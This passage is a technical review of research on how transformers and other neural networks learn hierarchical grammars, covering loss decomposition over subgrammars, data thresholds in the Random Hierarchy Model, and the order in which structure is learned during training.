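Schulz and colleagues call a model context-insensitive if it gives the strings of each subgrammar the same probabilities wherever that subgrammar can occur. For such a model, each sub-divergence is an ordinary KL divergence multiplied by the average number of times the subgrammar occurs in a sentence. They describe context-insensitivity as a strong assumption, and nothing in the design of a transformer enforces it. As evidence that it roughly holds, they report that training curves looked similar when they measured subgrammar errors after different prefixes. In a bracket language, a trained network's predictions also stayed accurate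 when more completed text came before the subgrammar. The predictions got worse when the preceding text left many brackets open, but such contexts are rare in the language and so have little effect on the average.

### Recursion multiplies the error

If a symbol can produce copies of itself, its error appears on both sides of the equation. Schulz and colleagues illustrate this with two rules:

```
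S → x                 probability p
S → ( S and S )       probability 1 − p
```

Each expansion of S creates two new copies with probability 1 − p, so it creates 2(1 − p) on average. This average is the expected recursion. Suppose a context-insensitive model has an average error of *c* each time the grammar expands an S. Its total error D on a sentence is then *c* for the first expansion plus D again for each new copy:

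$$D = c + 2(1-p)\,D \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad D = \frac{c}{1-2(1-p)} = \frac{c}{2p-1}$$

The factor 1/(2p − 1) is the average number of expansions in a sentence. It grows slowly at first and then very fast:

| p | New copies per expansion | Expansions per sentence | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.51 | 0.98 | 50 | 99 |

At p = 0.5 the average sentence is infinitely long, and any fixed error per expansion makes the divergence infinite too.

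This effect applies to whole sentences. The last column, which leaves out the end symbol, grows slightly faster than the number of expansions, so the error per token falls from 0.67*c* at p = 0.75 to 0.51*c* at p = 0.51. A grammar close to the limit has much longer sentences, but under these assumptions its average token is no harder to predict.

In the general version of the formula, Schulz and colleagues replace *c* with the sum of the divergences of the proper subgrammars, without weighting them by how often each subgrammar occurs. They again leave out the choice of rule. In the two-rule grammar, that choice is the main thing to learn, because a model that keeps track of the brackets can only be wrong about whether the next S will be *x* or another pair.

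To illustrate the effect, they trained a small two-layer transformer on this language with different values of p. The divergence rose steeply as p approached 0.5, as the formula suggests. The comparison is only qualitative, because each value of p needs its own training run and *c* may differ between runs. Languages with longer sentences also gave the networks more training steps in each pass through the data.

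### All the curves fall together

For their main training curves, Schulz and colleagues used a grammar with three parts in a fixed order. The names below are simplified, and the rule for S leaves out the marker tokens that open and close each part:

```
S     → PAIRS EXPR RUN
PAIRS → a PAIRS b (0.6) | c (0.4)
EXPR  → NUM (0.4) | NUM NUM (0.3) | EXPR * EXPR (0.15) | EXPR + EXPR (0.15)
RUN   → x RUN (0.8) | x (0.2)
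```

NUM stands for one of six digits. A finite automaton can handle RUN but not PAIRS, which is aⁿbⁿ with a *c* in the middle, so one might expect a network to master RUN before PAIRS.

The networks were very small transformers with one, two or four layers. The two-layer version that represents each token by 20 numbers has about 12,000 parameters, roughly a tenth as many as the networks of Snæbjarnarson and colleagues. The empirical finding is that the errors on all three parts fell at the same time during training. These errors and the error on the markers added up to the total throughout, as the derivation guarantees.

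Two other grammars gave the same result. One has four more levels nested inside the top one, each with its own markers. The other generates simple English-like sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. For that grammar, Schulz and colleagues compared an outer subgrammar with the rest of the language. Mitropolsky says they began with the opposite hypothesis, that networks would learn the simpler language first, as children do. Other experiments have found learning in stages, for example those by Cagnetta and Wyart and those in Parley's *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (2026).

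The choice of grammars may have favoured parallel learning. PAIRS, EXPR and RUN each occur exactly once in every sentence. In a simplified model of training, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that networks acquire skills one after another in order of frequency, so giving all the parts the same frequency removes one likely reason for networks to learn them at different times. Frequencies vary only somewhat more in the nested grammar, where the rule probabilities imply that an average sentence expands each of the five levels between 2.5 and 9.8 times. A grammar in which one part is a hundred times rarer than another would be a harder test of parallel learning.

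Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that they used only a few hand-written grammars and scaled-down models and did not study ambiguity. They describe all their grammars as unambiguous, but the EXPR rules give the string *1 + 2 + 3* two trees, since either plus sign can come from the first rule applied. The markers around EXPR keep this ambiguity from affecting the split into three parts. It would affect a finer split inside EXPR, because the probability of an ambiguous string is a sum over its trees, and the logarithm of a sum does not separate into terms.

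### Why the split does not imply parallel learning

A sum can fall while one of its terms rises. Suppose A and B each produce *x* or *y*, with *x* at 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and suppose a very limited model has to use the same probability *q* for *x* in both places. If training starts at q = 0.2, gradient descent raises *q* towards 0.5, where the total is lowest:

| q | Error on A | Error on B | Total |
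|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.146 | 0.037 | 1.182 |
| 0.5 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.736 |

The loss divides exactly over the parts of the grammar at every step. Even so, the total falls by more than a third while the error on B becomes ten times as large.

Schulz and colleagues therefore add a condition: an update that improves the model on one subgrammar must not make it worse on any other. Additivity then matters because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Write g_i for the gradient of the error on subgrammar i. A small step of size η down the total gradient changes the error on subgrammar j by approximately

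$$\Delta_j \approx -\eta\Big(\lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} g_i\cdot g_j\Big)$$

The squared length of g_j is the effect of subgrammar j's own update, which can only lower the error. The products are the effects of the other subgrammars' updates. Under the condition, none of these products is negative, so the error on j cannot rise.

This is a weak form of parallel learning, because the error may fall too slowly to notice. If A and B depend on separate parameters, and B's gradient stays close to zero for the first 10,000 steps, no update for A harms B and the condition holds, but the network still learns A first and B much later. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) describes a similar pattern for an objective that is a sum over many skills, where a network can acquire each skill abruptly and at a different time while the total falls smoothly.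 To explain curves that fall at similar speeds, a theory would also have to show that the gradients of the different parts are of similar size.

Whether the condition holds in these networks is unknown. Schulz and colleagues believe it does, because even their small networks probably have more parameters than such tiny grammars require, but they leave the test to later work. But Mitropolsky reports that a network trained on subgrammar A alone and then on B alone forgot A. This shows that updates for one subgrammar can damage another, though it doesn't refute the condition, which only has to hold during ordinary training, where every batch keeps reinforcing A.

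Parallel curves also don't prove that the condition holds. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) studied transformers learning to compare and sort numbers, and found that subskills learned in parallel can still interfere with one another, sometimes permanently. In larger language models, *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) attributes the slowdown in the loss to gradients from different examples that increasingly oppose each other, so that reducing the loss on some examples raises it on others. This result concerns individual examples rather than subgrammars, but it gives a reason to doubt that the condition would hold in a model with far more to learn.

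The corollary also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam rescales the gradients, so the update for the whole grammar is no longer the sum of the updates for its parts. *Physics of Skill Learning* compared training methods on two skills of unequal frequency. Under plain gradient descent, the ratio between their learning times grew in proportion to the imbalance. Under Adam it grew more slowly, and under a method that uses only the sign of each gradient it levelled off at 2. Some of the parallel learning that Schulz and colleagues observed may therefore come from the optimizer. Repeating their runs with plain gradient descent would test this. Taking a small training step on one subgrammar at each saved checkpoint, then measuring the error on the others, would test the corollary's condition directly.

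## Theory: how much data reveals each level of a hidden hierarchy

Splitting the loss over subgrammars works for any left-to-right model trained on any amount of data, so it doesn't show how many sentences a network needs. Cagnetta and Wyart estimate that number for the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM). They argue that a learner can use a regularity only if it stands out from the random variation in the training set, and that in these grammars the regularities that reflect higher levels of the tree are weaker.

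### The Random Hierarchy Model

An RHM grammar has four parameters: v symbols at each level, m rules for each hidden symbol, s symbols on the right-hand side of each rule, and L levels of rules. The experimenter draws m right-hand sides at random for each hidden symbol, never giving two symbols the same one. To make a sentence, a program picks one of the v root symbols at random, replaces it using one of its m rules, then replaces each of the resulting s symbols using the rules of the next level down. After L rounds, the sentence has s^L tokens.

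Here is a small grammar with v = 3, m = 2, s = 2 and L = 2, where level 1 is the lowest:

```
Level 2:   X → A B | C A     Y → B B | A C     Z → C C | B A
Level 1:   A → a a | b c     B → a b | c c     C → b a | c b
```

The root X can become *A B*, which can become *b c a b*. The grammar generates 24 of the 81 possible strings of four tokens, each equally often. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) use "synonyms" to mean two right-hand sides of the same symbol, such as *a a* and *b c*. Swapping one synonym for another keeps the sentence grammatical and doesn't change the tree above them.

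In Cagnetta and Wyart's main example, v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. Such a grammar generates 67 million eight-token sentences, out of about 1.1 trillion possible strings. The network has to predict the eighth token from the other seven.

### Correlations fade with distance in the tree

Cagnetta and Wyart measure the correlation between two positions by comparing how often two symbols μ and ν occur there together with how often they would if the positions were independent:

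$$C(\mu,\nu) = P(\mu \text{ and } \nu) - P(\mu)\,P(\nu)$$

In the small grammar, the fourth token is equally likely to be *a*, *b* or *c*. If the third token is *a*, the fourth must be *a* or *b*, because the only pairs that start with *a* are *a a* and *a b*. So the probability of *c* falls from 1/3 to 0. Knowing only that the first token is *a* helps much less, changing the probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* to 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. The third and fourth tokens come from a single rule, but the path from the first token up to the root and down to the fourth passes through three rules, and the random choice at each one weakens the connection.

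In general, let ℓ be the level of the lowest symbol in the tree that lies above both tokens. The path between them passes through 2ℓ − 1 rules. For large v and m, the typical size of the correlation is

$$C_\ell = \sqrt{\frac{1 - m/v^{s-1}}{v^3\, m^{2\ell-1}}}$$

which falls by a factor of m with each level.

A learner has to estimate these correlations from a limited number of sentences, P, with a typical error of 1/(v√P). In the main example, 10,000 sentences give an error of about 0.00031. The typical correlation between the last token and its neighbour is 0.0017, which is easy to detect. For the two tokens before that, it is 0.00021, which is smaller than the error, and for the first four tokens of the sentence, it is 0.000026.

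Setting the correlation equal to the error gives the number of sentences at which each level starts to become detectable:

$$P_\ell = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-1}}{1 - m/v^{s-1}}$$

The numerator counts the choices that can separate the two tokens: v possible symbols where their branches meet, and m possible rules at each of the 2ℓ − 1 steps between them. The denominator is there because correlations vanish when m = v^(s−1), the largest number of rules allowed. Raising ℓ by one adds a rule to each side of the path, so each level costs m² times as much data as the one below. With m = 8 that is a factor of 64:

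| Highest level detected | Earlier tokens the learner can use | Sentences needed | Average number of possible last tokens | Upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 32 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 340 | 8.7 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 21,800 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 | 0.54 |

The last column is the logarithm of the column before it. These values are upper bounds because the number of possible last tokens varies by context, and the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average.

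The second column is the effective context window. A network may accept all seven tokens as input, but with 10,000 training sentences it can learn reliably only from the nearest. The window grows roughly as a power of P. In this example, doubling the window takes 64 times as much data. Cagnetta and Wyart conjecture that a similar relationship holds in natural text, and tested it on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles.

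### From equal correlations to hidden symbols

Detecting a correlation with distant tokens is only part of the task, because there are far too many combinations of distant tokens to learn one by one. The learner needs the hidden symbols that summarize them, and the same correlations reveal these symbols too. In the small grammar, each of the six possible opening pairs gives these probabilities for the last token:

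| Opening pair | Last token *a* | Last token *b* | Last token *c* | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a a | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | A |
| b c | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | A |
| a b | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | B |
| c c | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | B |
| b a | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | C |
| c b | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | C |

The learner's data does not include the last column. But *a a* and *b c* have identical rows, because everything outside the pair depends on A and not on which rule expanded it. A learner can therefore recover the three hidden symbols, though not their names, by grouping pairs with identical rows.

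It can then replace each pair with its group and repeat the procedure one level up. The next round is easier in one respect, because hidden symbols correlate more strongly with the last token than individual tokens do. In the small grammar, knowing the first token shifts the probability of any last token by at most 1/12, while knowing the first hidden symbol shifts it by up to 1/6. Cagnetta and Wyart therefore argue that a training set large enough to relate distant pairs of tokens to the last token is also large enough to recover the hidden symbols above those pairs.

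Grouping also lets the learner handle sentences it has never seen. Suppose the training set contains *a a a b* but not *b c a b*. A learner that has grouped *b c* with *a a* can predict that *b* follows *b c a*, whereas one that only counts whole strings has no basis for predicting the last token.

Counting whole strings, as an n-gram model does, soon requires an impossible amount of data. In the main example, the model would have to see most of the 67 million possible sentences, while a learner that groups pairs would need 1.4 million. With a fourth level of rules, sentences would have 16 tokens, and the n-gram model would have to see most of about 10¹⁵ sentences, while the learner that groups pairs would need about 89 million. The data needed for grouping still grows exponentially with the number of levels, but so does sentence length, so the data needed grows only as a power of the length.

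Once the learner has the hidden symbols, it needs relatively few sentences to learn to predict the last token. In the main example, that token depends on its neighbour and two hidden symbols, one for the pair before them and one for the first four tokens. Each combination of these three appears about once in 16,000 sentences. The learner therefore needs most of the 1.4 million sentences to discover the hidden symbols.

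### How well the learning curves matched

Cagnetta and Wyart tested these predictions on three-layer transformers with only attention layers. As the training set grew, the loss fell in steps. The training set sizes at which it fell and the values it reached roughly matched the predictions. They describe the agreement as qualitative.

They also trained transformers that received only part of the sentence. The loss of a network given one or three earlier tokens followed that of the full network through the first one or two drops, then stopped improving however much data the network had. This is good evidence that the later drops come from using more distant tokens rather than from better use of the nearby ones.

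Convolutional networks allowed a more exact test of the first two steps. Cagnetta and Wyart varied m, the number of rules per symbol, and divided each training-set size by the predicted threshold. The curves then lined up, as they should if the formula has the right dependence on m. However, the third step occurred with less data than predicted, and the data needed for the first step grew in proportion to the length of the input, which is not in the formula. Theories of simpler networks predict a similar need for extra data when only a few of many inputs matter, because the network has to learn which ones they are.

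### Transformers and convolutional networks

The early third step has a likely explanation in the design of convolutional networks. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, start from the fact that these networks apply the same filter at every position. When such a network has learned to group the pairs nearest the last token, it can recognize the same pairs everywhere in the sentence. From then on it can look for correlations between the last token and distant hidden symbols, which are stronger than those with distant tokens. From the second level onwards, the exponent of m in the threshold then rises by one per level instead of two:

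| Level | Without sharing across positions, v·m^(2ℓ−1) | With sharing, v·m^(ℓ+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21,800 | 21,800 |
| 3 | 1.4 million | 175,000 |
| 4 | 89 million | 1.4 million |

The figures are for v = 32 and m = 8, and include the same denominator as before.

To compare the two designs, Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer transformers and convolutional networks on grammars with four levels, using a fresh batch of 128 sentences at every step. In their theory, learning each level eventually reduces the remaining excess loss by a factor of v^(s−1)/m, which is 4 in the main example. If each level needs 64 times as much data as the one before, the excess loss falls with the amount of data P as P^(−1/3). If each level needs 8 times as much, the excess loss falls as P^(−2/3). For several values of v and m, the transformers followed the slower rate predicted for each grammar, and the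 convolutional networks followed the faster one. A series of separate steps can thus look like a smooth power law, like the one the loss of large language models follows as their training data increases.

The two designs differ in more than their filters, so Cagnetta and colleagues ran two controls. The convolutional networks used plain gradient descent and the transformers used Adam. When the researchers switched a transformer to plain gradient descent, it learned later but its loss fell at the same rate. They also built networks in which each unit still saw only a few neighbouring symbols but every position had its own filter. These networks learned as fast as the convolutional ones for the first two steps, then slowed down, and their curve had the same shape as the transformers'. This suggests that the convolutional networks' advantage comes from sharing filters across positions rather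 than from each filter's narrow view.

Because these runs used fresh data, they cannot show by themselves that transformers need more data rather than just more training. But Cagnetta and Wyart had seen the same difference at the third step with fixed training sets. The convolutional networks also had an advantage they would not have with natural language, because their filters covered exactly s symbols without overlapping, so each filter lined up with one rule of the grammar. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that attention may be more useful when the tree varies from sentence to sentence.

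### Changing what the network predicts

The slower rate for transformers may also depend on training them to predict only the last token. Korchinski and colleagues trained transformers to fill in tokens hidden at random positions, in a grammar with four levels. The amount of data the transformers needed grew as v·m^(L+1), the same rate as for convolutional networks, which is v·m⁵ for four levels. The rate that Cagnetta and colleagues found for transformers would have given v·m⁷. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) derives the same m^(L+1) growth for diffusion models, which also learn by restoring tokens.

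A plausible reason is that hiding tokens throughout the sentence gives the network a nearby target at every position, so it can learn to group the pairs there without relying on their weak correlation with the end of the sentence. No experiment has tested this. The two studies also measured success differently. Cagnetta and colleagues tracked the loss, while Korchinski and colleagues checked whether a small classifier could identify the root from the network's internal activity. If the nearby targets are the reason, the steepest thresholds overstate how much data a language model needs, because language models are also trained to predict at every position.

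Korchinski and colleagues were mainly interested in a larger change, in which the learner predicts hidden symbols instead of tokens. When a model predicts tokens, the correlations it uses get weaker at each higher level, because the symbols it needs to group are further up the tree while its target stays at the bottom. If the learner instead predicts neighbouring hidden symbols after learning the first level of them, the path from a group of symbols to its target again passes through three rules, as it did for tokens. The learner can repeat this at every level, so it needs about v·m³ sentences whatever the depth of the tree. In the main example, that is roughly the second threshold, 21,800, for every level below the root.

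They proved this for an algorithm that alternates between predicting and grouping, under conditions on the grammar that they expect to hold for random rules and large vocabularies. They then trained a network with data2vec, an existing method. The network receives a sentence with some tokens hidden and predicts the internal activity of a slowly updated copy of itself that receives the whole sentence. In grammars with four levels, the data it needed grew as m to the power 2.8, close to the predicted exponent of 3 and well below the exponent of 5 for filling in tokens. They argue for why data2vec succeeds from two assumptions, one of which they checked numerically.

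Using tokens as targets therefore accounts for much of the data needed to learn higher levels. Far fewer of the same sentences contain enough information to learn the tree. Korchinski and colleagues suggest that the brain may predict targets other than tokens, which could help explain why children need much less language than large models. They have not tested the idea on natural text.

### When the learner also has to find the tree

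Because the RHM's tree has a fixed shape, the learner never has to work out where one part of a sentence ends and the next begins. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* removes this simplification by giving each hidden symbol m₂ rules that produce pairs and m₃ rules that produce triples. A sentence from a grammar with three levels can then have from 8 to 27 tokens.

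Varying the tree makes the grammar ambiguous. No two symbols can produce the same pair, and no two can produce the same triple, but a pair may also occur inside a triple:

```
A → a b
B → a b c
```

If a sentence contains *a b c*, the first two tokens may come from A and *c* from the next part, or all three may come from B. English has the same problem in sentences that begin *the complex houses*, where *houses* can be a noun or a verb. The learner must look at more of the sentence to resolve the ambiguity.

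Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart gave their networks an easier task than language modelling. Each training sentence was labelled with its root symbol, and the network had to name the root of new sentences. Children and language models never receive such labels, but Parley and colleagues expect correlations between distant parts of a sentence to play a similar role when the task is to predict tokens instead.

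They devised an algorithm that learns the rules from the labelled sentences, starting at the lowest level:

1. For every pair of adjacent tokens, measure how the presence of the pair, anywhere in the sentence, changes the probability of each root. Most pairs that straddle a boundary or form part of a triple have only a weak effect, so discard the pairs below a threshold.
2. Sort the remaining pairs into v groups with similar effects on the root. Each group stands for a hidden symbol.
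3. For every triple, subtract the effect of the pairs inside it. If the remainder resembles the effect of one of the groups, assign the triple to that group.
4. Mark every stretch of every sentence that one of the groups could have produced, then repeat the procedure with these stretches in place of tokens.

Step 4 marks many stretches by mistake. In the example above, it would mark *a b* as an A even where the three tokens came from B. The algorithm still works if the vocabulary is large, because these false candidates correlate with the root much more weakly than the real ones do. It therefore keeps all the candidates without resolving each ambiguity as it arises, and uses statistics from many sentences to determine which combinations matter.

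The amount of data again depends on the faintest correlation the learner has to detect. When triple rules far outnumber pair rules, the predicted number of sentences is

$$P^* \approx \left(\frac{2}{p_2^2}\right)^{L-1} v\, m_3\, m_2^{L-1}$$

where p₂ is the probability that a symbol produces a pair. The factor m₃ comes from the lowest level, where the learner has to identify the triples. The levels above contribute only m₂ each, because most of the usable correlation comes from sentences whose higher rules all produce pairs. There are fewer pair rules, so they obscure the root less. Such sentences are rarer in deeper trees, which accounts for the first factor. With pairs and triples equally likely, it is 8 for each level above the lowest.

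Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart tested the formula on convolutional networks by changing the vocabulary size, v. When each symbol had one pair rule and v triple rules, there was little ambiguity, and the formula predicted that the data needed would grow as v². When a quarter of all pairs and triples were grammatical and the tree had three levels, it predicted v⁵, so doubling the vocabulary would require 32 times as much data. In both cases, the learning curves for different vocabularies coincided once the researchers divided the training-set sizes by the prediction. When 60% or 80% of pairs and triples were grammatical, many sentences had several possible roots, and the loss fell to the lowest value any classifier could reach, which the researchers calculated from the grammar.

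Transformers also followed the v² prediction, in trees of two and three levels. These trees had only one pair rule per symbol, so m₂ is 1 and the factor m₂^(L−1) stays at 1 for any number of levels. The transformer results therefore support the part of the formula that concerns the lowest level, but they do not show how the amount of data needed grows when higher levels have many rules too. Only the convolutional networks were tested on that case.

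Networks can also differ greatly in how much data they need, even when that amount grows at similar rates. With three levels, a convolutional network with separate filters for pairs and triples needed far less data than a transformer, and an ordinary convolutional network fell between the two. The specialized network had the rule lengths built in, whereas a learner of natural language would have to discover them.

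### What is proved about gradient descent

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart prove that, for large vocabularies, steps 1 to 3 of their algorithm recover the right rules with high probability if the correlations are exact. They also calculate how many sentences are needed to estimate those correlations well enough. The claim that a deep network trained by gradient descent needs about the same number is a conjecture. The matching curves support it, but they do not establish that networks group strings the way the algorithm does, because any method that relies on the same correlations would face the same noise and could show the same growth. Cagnetta and Wyart likewise had no proof connecting their thresholds to gradient descent.

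*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since closed part of this gap for trees of fixed shape. It proves that a deep convolutional network trained by gradient descent can learn to identify the root of an RHM sentence from roughly m^L labelled examples, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. This agrees with an earlier estimate based on correlations, under which a shallow network would need about m^(s^L) examples. For m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, that is about 512 examples for the deep network and 16.8 million for the shallow one. Experiments support the estimate for shallow networks, but the paper proves only the result for deep ones.

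Their proof uses the grouping idea directly. They train one layer at a time, from the bottom up, to predict the root from only the first s symbols at its level. The best prediction is the probability of each root given those symbols. Synonyms give the same probabilities, so the trained layer produces nearly the same output for all of them, and the next layer can treat that output as a single symbol. The layers learn the hidden symbols even though they are trained only to predict the root, because the hidden symbol captures what the first s symbols reveal about the root.

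Training each layer separately turns a hard problem into a series of regressions that gradient descent can solve reliably. The proof does not cover ordinary training, which changes all the layers at once. Ren and colleagues also build the branching factor s into the network, so that its filters line up with the rules, and they assume that strings from different hidden symbols predict noticeably different roots. They show that this assumption usually holds when the rules are random. Their theorem does not extend to transformers, trees of varying shape or token prediction.

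## Learning curves: the order in which structure is acquired

Experiments have found that the order in which networks learn structure within a single training run depends on the language. Networks may use nearby tokens before distant ones, learn long dependencies by building on short sequences they already know, separate broad word classes before narrow ones, or improve at everything together. This order can't be determined just from how much data each level of a tree requires.

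### Near before far, but not in every grammar

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trained transformers to predict the last token of the four-token sentences described earlier, whose random grammars they call the Random Language Model. The third token helps directly, because a single rule produces both it and the fourth. The first two tokens help only through the hidden symbol above them and the root.

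A predictor that uses only the third token has a higher entropy floor than one that uses all three. With 48 symbols and dense rules (β = 1.2, many likely pairs), the loss fell to the one-token floor, stayed there while the number of training steps grew about a thousandfold, and then fell to the three-token floor. With sparse rules (β = 6, few likely pairs), it fell to the three-token floor in a single drop. Relative to the third token, the first two carried more information in the sparse grammars than in the dense ones, so the single drop did not happen because they mattered less.

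By repeating the runs with different vocabulary sizes, V, the researchers measured how the training time grows:

| Grammar | Steps to use the third token | Steps to use the first two |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, β = 1.2 | V^1.00 | V^3.04 |
| Intermediate, β = 2 | V^0.73 | V^2.06 |
| Sparse, β = 6 | V^0.44, for all three tokens together | – |

In a dense grammar, doubling the vocabulary doubles the time for the first stage and multiplies the time for the second by about eight. With 64 symbols, the networks did not complete the second stage within the training budget. In a sparse grammar, doubling the vocabulary increases the training time by only about a third.

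The exponents for the second stage have wide margins of error, ±0.34 and ±0.37, and the runs at β = 2 used a smaller network. The exponent of 1.00 is less precise than it looks, because it rises to 1.45 with the stricter cut-off mentioned earlier. The end of the stage evidently slows more than the beginning as the vocabulary grows.

Sparse grammars also required fewer layers. At β = 6, one layer was enough. At β = 2, one-layer networks matched two-layer networks at first but stopped improving before they reached the three-token floor. This may be because a network has to represent the hidden symbols to use distant tokens in a dense grammar, but not in a sparse one.

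### Signal and noise under Adam

Some of this does not depend on trees. When Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta shortened the sentences to two tokens, so that a single rule produced each sentence, the training time still grew as V in dense grammars and as √V in sparse ones. They explain both exponents with the linear model mentioned earlier, which is a table with one adjustable number for every pair of tokens. Raising the number for *a* and *b* makes *b* more probable after *a*.

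Because Adam scales each update by the recent size of the gradient, a number whose gradient is mostly noise moves at a speed set by the ratio of its average gradient μ (the signal) to the gradient's standard deviation σ (the noise). If the number has to move a distance D, the time it takes is

$$t \approx \frac{D}{\eta\sqrt{B}}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}$$

where η is the learning rate and B the number of sentences in a batch.

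In a sparse grammar, about one sentence in V begins with a given token, where V is the vocabulary size, and the other sentences carry no information about what follows that token. The signal therefore shrinks to 1/V, but the noise shrinks only to 1/√V. With 100 symbols, the signal is 0.01 and the noise is 0.1, a ratio of 1 to 10. With 400 symbols, the signal is 0.0025 and the noise is 0.05, a ratio of 1 to 20. Quadrupling the vocabulary therefore doubles the time needed, apart from a logarithmic factor in the distance.

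In a dense grammar, every token can follow every other with roughly similar probability, and the signal is the weak correlation C between the two tokens. A stronger correlation pulls harder on the numbers in the table, but it also means that they have further to go, so C cancels out:

| Grammar | Distance D | Signal μ | Noise σ | Time under Adam | Time under plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
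| Sparse | about ln V | 1/V | 1/√V | √V | V |
| Dense | V²C | C | 1/V | V | V² |

The last two columns leave out the logarithm. Plain gradient descent does not divide by the noise, so its times are longer, but it too learns sparse grammars faster.

When the researchers trained the table itself with two sentences per batch, its learning times matched the prediction. The match with transformers is harder to interpret. In sparse grammars, the argument holds only for batches smaller than about V, but the transformers that learned four-token sentences were trained on grammars with at most 64 symbols, using 128 sentences per batch. With batches that large, the theory predicts that learning time stops growing as a power of V, yet the fitted exponent was still 0.44. The argument also does not cover the V³ stage. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta leave open whether that stage depends on how well distant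 correlations stand out from sampling noise, as in the theory of the Random Hierarchy Model.

### Distance or strength

In a tree, the nearest token is usually also the most informative, so a network that learns the strongest regularity first will appear to learn the nearest first. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, pulled the two apart with a language that has no tree. Each token depends on the twelve before it, in three groups of four. Every group has its own table of preferences for the next token, and the experimenter sets how strongly each table counts. (A process like this, in which a fixed number of preceding tokens determines the probabilities of the next one, is a Markov chain.)

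They trained one-layer transformers to predict every token of such sequences. For comparison, they also trained networks that could look back only four or eight tokens. When the nearest group counted most, the full network's predictions first came close to those of the four-token network, then to those of the eight-token network. The full network used all twelve tokens only after that. Learning also went in stages when they reversed the order of importance, so nearness does not produce the stages.

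The stages also depend on how much the groups differ in strength. When each group counted 1.5 times as much as the next, the loss fell in three distinct stages. At 1.3 times, the stages began to merge. When all three groups counted equally, the network learned one of them first, apparently by chance, and then the other two together.

A transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights for how much every earlier position counts. In these networks, all three heads first settled on the most important group. Later, one head moved to the next group while the others adjusted to compensate. When the heads started out identical, they never got beyond the first group. Yüksel and colleagues proved versions of both phases of this process for a simplified regression task, under conditions on the starting values. They analysed the phases separately and assumed that the second starts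 close to where the first ends, so they did not prove that the heads pass from one to the other.

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) offers a more general reason for the flat stretches. It studies transformers that must infer the rules of a Markov chain from the input sequence. During training, their loss paused at the values that predictors using fewer preceding tokens would reach. The paper shows that these simpler predictors are nearly stationary points, where the gradient almost vanishes even though better solutions exist. Training slows near these points because small gradients produce only small changes to the parameters.

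Learning also proceeds in stages when the tree shape varies between sentences. Parley trained GPT-2-style transformers to predict the last token of sentences from the grammars with pair and triple rules described earlier. With three levels, a sentence can have any of 1,872 tree shapes. The test sentences all had the shape in which every rule produces three symbols, which has 27 tokens and occurs in only about one training sentence in 8,000. The loss again fell in stages, and Parley could calculate the height of each plateau from the grammar. Early on, the networks relied on the last two or three tokens and confused pairs with parts of triples. In later stages they also used hidden symbols, whose wider context resolved such ambiguities. The sharp stages of the Random Hierarchy Model are therefore not just a result of its single tree shape, although Parley's grammars share its fixed depth and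 equally likely rules.

### Short sequences as scaffolding

The fact that a network learns one step before another does not show that the earlier step helps with the later one. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to vary how well the network knows the short sequences. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, did this with a rule modelled on *either ... or*. They generated a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and inserted 1,000 instances of the rule, each consisting of an opening symbol, a stretch of ordinary tokens and a closing symbol.

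In one version of the corpus, the sequence between the two symbols was random and almost never occurred elsewhere. In the other, it came from a list of 100 phrases, each of which also occurred 1,000 times outside the rule, so an LSTM could learn the phrases independently of the symbols around them.

The network trained on familiar phrases learned to predict the closing symbol sooner, but only after phrases it knew. When the test put random tokens between the symbols, it never learned to predict the closing symbol, whereas the network trained on random stretches did. Saphra and Lopez then estimated how much the opening symbol alone contributed to the prediction. By this measure too, the network trained on familiar phrases associated the two symbols earlier. Its prediction of the closing symbol grew stronger with each token of the phrase, which indicates that it treated the opening symbol and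 the phrase as a unit.

Gradient size could also explain the faster learning. Random tokens cause large errors, and the gradients from those errors can drown out the weak signal that links the two symbols. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge this possibility and confirm that the gradients differ. Gradient size alone would not predict the growing interaction between the opening symbol and the phrase, so that interaction is better evidence that the network builds on short sequences. However, the phrases were only memorized strings. Speakers of a natural language can replace parts of a phrase, and a network that learned a whole class of phrases might generalize the rule better.

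### Broad before narrow

Linguists also disagree about how learners acquire word classes. Learners may start with a few broad classes, such as verbs, and later discover that some verbs behave differently. Or they may start with the behaviour of individual words and gradually find what those words have in common. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) used nested categories to test which path a transformer takes.

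Every sentence of their language contains a token from each of four categories, in the order M, N, P, Q. Each category has 40 tokens. N, P and Q divide into halves, and the halves of P and Q divide again:

```
M  N1  P11  Q11
M  N1  P12  Q12
M  N2  P21  Q21
M  N2  P22  Q22
```

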